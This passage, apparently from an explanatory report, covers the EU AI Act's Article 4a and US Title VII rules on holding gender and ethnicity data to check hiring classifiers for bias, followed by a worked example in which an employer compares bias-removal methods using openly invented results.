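### Is it legal to hold the labels?

European Union data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and some other traits. Gender is not one of these traits, so an employer can hold data on it under the ordinary rules for personal data.

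Article 4a of the EU's AI Act now allows companies to process specially protected data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the article and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The act previously gave this permission only to providers, the companies that develop a system, and only for high-risk systems. The regulation extends it to providers of other systems and to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, on the grounds that their actions can also cause bias.

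The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows this processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company has to secure the data, limit their reuse and record why it needed them. It may not let other parties access them, so an employer cannot simply send applicants' ethnicity to a software supplier for testing. It also has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This could make it harder to repeat the checks later.

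Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, will have to do so once their obligations start. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment moved that start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both deliberate differences in treatment and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral requirement screens out more of one group and the employer cannot show that the job calls for it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the disparate-impact rules still cover AI hiring tools. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment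 Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

The federal government now opposes those rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, mentions a June 2026 federal memo's argument that enforcing them contradicts Title VII itself. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate-impact case that could affect employment law is also headed to the Supreme Court.

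Withdrawing guidelines does not repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) describes a man who alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. As of December 2026, US employers therefore still have a legal reason to measure results by group, though a court ruling could change that.

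Title VII also forbids employers to reduce a gap by adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. Setting separate thresholds for men and women is therefore risky. Removal methods such as LEACE need gender labels only for fitting, but an edit that increases women's scores relative to men's, as in the earlier example, could raise the same legal question.

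### A decision about the applicants

Suppose an employer is considering a projection method to remove gender from the applicant classifier. Applicants have stated their gender on a separate form. The employer writes down that the true-positive-rate gap should be at most 10 points and that κ will probably fall from 0.8 to about 0.6 as more women apply. It then tests three classifiers on another 1,000 applicants with the same mix of groups as before, and gets these invented results:

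| | No removal | Balanced groups | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for suited men | 95% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy for unsuited women | 95% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy for suited women | 60% | 78% | 68% |
| Accuracy for unsuited men | 60% | 78% | 68% |
| Spuriousness score | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Probe's accuracy at predicting gender | 97% | 95% | 79% |
| Decisions that change when gender is edited | 24% | 3% | 11% |

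The employer drops projection, although the probe result alone would favor it, since 79% is just below κ. Projection has a true-positive-rate gap of 16 points, and editing gender still changes 11% of its decisions. It also fails the clean-classifier check. Before projection, the clean classifier was right for 80% of every group. Afterward, it is right for 81% of the applicants who fit the usual link and 66% of those who don't.

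Balancing does better. At κ = 0.6, its average accuracy would be 80.4%, compared with 81% for no removal. The probe can still predict gender from the representation, but the employer promised only that decisions would be fair. The true-positive-rate gap is 4 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 13, so the employer cannot yet be confident that the gap is within the limit of 10.

The employer uses the balanced classifier only at the office that supplied the data, because it has no results from anywhere else. The classifier may put applicants forward for interview, but a person reads the 500 applications that it would reject. If the measured gap stays at 4 points, the employer will need results from about 2,200 applicants, 1,200 more than it has now, to bring the upper end of the interval down to 10 points.
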